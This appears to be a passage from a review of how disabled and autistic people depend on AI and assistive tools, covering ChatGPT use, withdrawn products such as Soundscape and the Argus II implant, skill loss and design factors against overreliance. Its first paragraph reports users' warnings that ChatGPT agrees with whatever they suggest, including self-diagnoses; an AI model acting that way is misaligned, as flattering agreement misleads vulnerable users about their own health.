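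*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar benefits and worries in an analysis of 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. Some people used ChatGPT to start tasks they felt stuck on, to calm down or to soften a blunt email. One person told it they were overwhelmed at a public pool and said the reply helped. Others warned that ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever a user suggests, including a self-diagnosis.

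One person came to run every email through ChatGPT and described the result as "computer algorithms interacting with people through me". They called this the "ultimate masking"; masking is the tiring effort of hiding autistic traits to fit in. These posts show that both benefits and harms occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people with strong opinions may be more likely to post.

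Users can ask for advice that suits them better, but they give up some privacy to do so. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes a study by Carik and colleagues of 61 Reddit groups, in which users found the default answers too neurotypical, so they told the model their preferences and neurotype. But *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) notes that other autistic users feared that disclosing their autism would lead to stigmatising answers or expose them if the data leaked.

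According to *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), job coaches generally found an AI avatar helpful for practising social situations, but hard to tailor to different autistic people. According to *NeuroBridge* (2025), most such tools make autistic people adapt to everyone else. NeuroBridge instead uses AI to help non-autistic people understand autistic communication. If a manager gives vague instructions, teaching the manager to be clearer might help more than giving an autistic worker a chatbot to decode them.

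### When the supplier withdraws

Users can lose a tool they depend on even if they check its every output carefully. Soundscape, Microsoft's navigation app for blind walkers, had tens of thousands of users worldwide, according to FutureScot's *Scottish Tech Army launches Soundscape service for visually impaired people*. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Soundscape* says that the company removed the app from the App Store and published its code for others to develop. Existing copies would work only until 30 August 2023, when Microsoft would also stop supporting the online services behind them. Smith, writing for the Irish sight-loss charity NCBI, argued that the withdrawal went against Microsoft's mission.

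The open code made a replacement possible. On 31 August 2023, *Introducing Soundscape from the Scottish Tech Army* (TechArmy_Kirsty, 2023) announced a free app that copied the original as closely as possible. One user could not transfer their saved places, another could not download the app in Serbia, and a third in Stockholm found that it listed no nearby streets. Double Tap's *Soundscape Community Brings Popular Navigation App Back* describes a second free successor, which one of the original creators developed with NCBI.

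By December 2025, Soundscape had an Android version with offline maps, according to the Scottish Tech Army's *Newsletter* (2025). People who use those maps depend less on servers, but they still need someone to maintain the app. Double Tap's *Soundscape Beta for Android & First Look At Dot Pad X* reports that volunteers led the Android work and hoped charities would share the small running costs.

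Toyota's BLAID project ended before anyone could depend on it. In *Wearable Mobility Device for the Blind and Visually Impaired*, Toyota announced on 7 March 2016 that it was developing a device, worn around the shoulders, to help blind people find their way inside offices and shopping malls. Barak Ventura and colleagues report that Toyota invested nearly $300 million and cancelled the project before release, but they do not date the cancellation. Blind people still had their canes, dogs and existing apps, but did not get the device meant to fill the gaps those leave. Barak Ventura and colleagues argue that large companies' changing commitments also drive out smaller developers whose products might have lasted.

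A company's withdrawal can do far more harm when its device is inside the body. Second Sight's Argus II sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to an implant in the retina, giving some blind people a limited form of vision. It was not an AI product, but its users relied on one company in much the same way. Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company* reports that more than 350 people received it. Second Sight stopped making it in 2019, and in March 2020 it ended upgrades and announced it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees. Patients said they learned of this second-hand.

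In November 2020 one user's video processor shattered, and he had to ask the public for a refurbished one. The company later said it had a limited number of external parts and could advise doctors remotely, but it no longer repaired the implants. Users could have an ageing implant surgically removed or leave it in place, where it might cause complications or interfere with MRI scans.

MedTech Dive reports that Second Sight merged with another company in 2022 and that its successor, Cortigent, has acknowledged that the 2020 layoffs made it harder to support existing users. According to Neurotech Reports, Cortigent's auditors have since expressed substantial doubt that it can stay in business.

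Before relying heavily on a tool, a user could ask whether it works offline, whether they can export their saved data, how much notice the maker promises before ending support, and whether anyone else could maintain it. Open code would not have repaired a broken retinal implant, so an implant supplier could set aside money and spare parts before the first operation.

### Lost skills

The clearest example of a lost skill comes from one person using a device without AI. *Depending on Independence* (Fussenegger and Spiel, 2022) describes the first author's daily life with assistive technology after a spinal cord injury. A device that held the wheelchair in place made it easier to move between the chair and the bed. A11y Paradise's *First Person* recounts that the author gradually lost the ability to make the move without the device, and discovered this only when it broke. This account is first-hand,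 but nobody measured the skill before and after, and one case cannot show how common such losses are.

In the same account, early speech recognition software built up a skill by unintentionally retraining the author's handwriting. An assistive tool can therefore strengthen or weaken an ability, depending on what it leaves the user to do.

The evidence about AI is weaker still. The person who ran every email through ChatGPT felt unable to write one without it, but they may have lost only their confidence, not their skill. Ma and colleagues suggest that handing over planning and structuring could cause skills to atrophy, but they did not test anyone's skills.

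*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models could weaken people's reasoning, writing and judgement at the same time. Losing a narrow skill may be acceptable when a machine can reliably do the task instead, as calculators do arithmetic, but language models are not yet reliable in all these areas. *Brainrot* (2026) defines over-reliance as delegating so much to AI that it comes "at the expense of one's own capabilities". Under that definition, a researcher has to show that a heavy user has lost a capability before calling them over-reliant.

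No study appears to have measured whether disabled people lose skills by using AI. To measure this, researchers could test people without the tool, randomly give half of them access to it, and test everyone again without it after six months. The comparison group is essential because some conditions reduce people's abilities whether or not they use AI. The researchers should also score confidence separately from performance.

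A user can decide which skills are worth practising. Suppose a transfer aid breaks twice a year, and a person who cannot manage without it loses eight hours each time. Practising without the aid for five minutes a week takes about four hours a year and could save 16. This is worthwhile if the practice is safe and frequent enough to preserve the skill. Someone whose condition will soon make unaided transfers impossible would do better to arrange a spare device or a person to call.

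### Which design factors have evidence behind them

The table orders design factors by the strongest kind of evidence for each. Most of the experiments measured whether people accepted wrong answers over a few minutes or hours, which is only one part of harmful dependence.

| Strongest evidence | Design factor | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Making an error easy to see | Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the largest mazes | The participants could see the maze |
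| Experiment | Showing where several AI descriptions disagree | Blind participants rightly flagged far more claims than with a single description | The images were difficult, and nobody counted missed errors |
| Experiment | Making people decide first, ask for the AI's answer or wait for it | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions | The participants could examine the pictures themselves |
| Survey | Support and training | 111 of 426 autistic adults raised this when explaining how satisfied they were with their technology | Satisfaction does not show that people rely on a tool appropriately |
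| Interview | Asking about the user's situation before giving advice | The chatbot's assumptions worried four of 11 autistic workers, but the human's follow-up questions put off seven | Nobody tested which approach led to better results at work |
| Interview | Backup for power and internet failures | Disabled people using technology at home called it essential | Nobody compared homes with and without it |
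| Argument | Open code, offline use and data that users can export | Open code let others continue Soundscape | This is one case with no comparison |
| Argument | Deliberate friction, such as asking for the user's own draft first | Ma and colleagues propose friction to prevent dependence | Nobody has tested it with these users |

The survey finding comes from *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, and the finding on backup comes from *Assistive technology in the home is choice and control, it's freedom*. The table leaves out showing a confidence percentage because this made no significant difference in the experiment with the meal pictures.

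Barak Ventura and colleagues suggest that AI could monitor how people use a tool and offer personal support to keep them engaged. This could help someone who stopped because a setting was wrong, but it could also push someone to keep using a tool they had good reason to leave, especially if the company measures success by continued use.

Friction has a similar problem. A chatbot that asks users for a draft first might help the person who could no longer send an email alone. But another user valued ChatGPT because it took over the "starting", and requiring a draft would block that person at the step where they most need help. Until someone tests friction with both kinds of user, it is safer to let people choose whether to turn it on.
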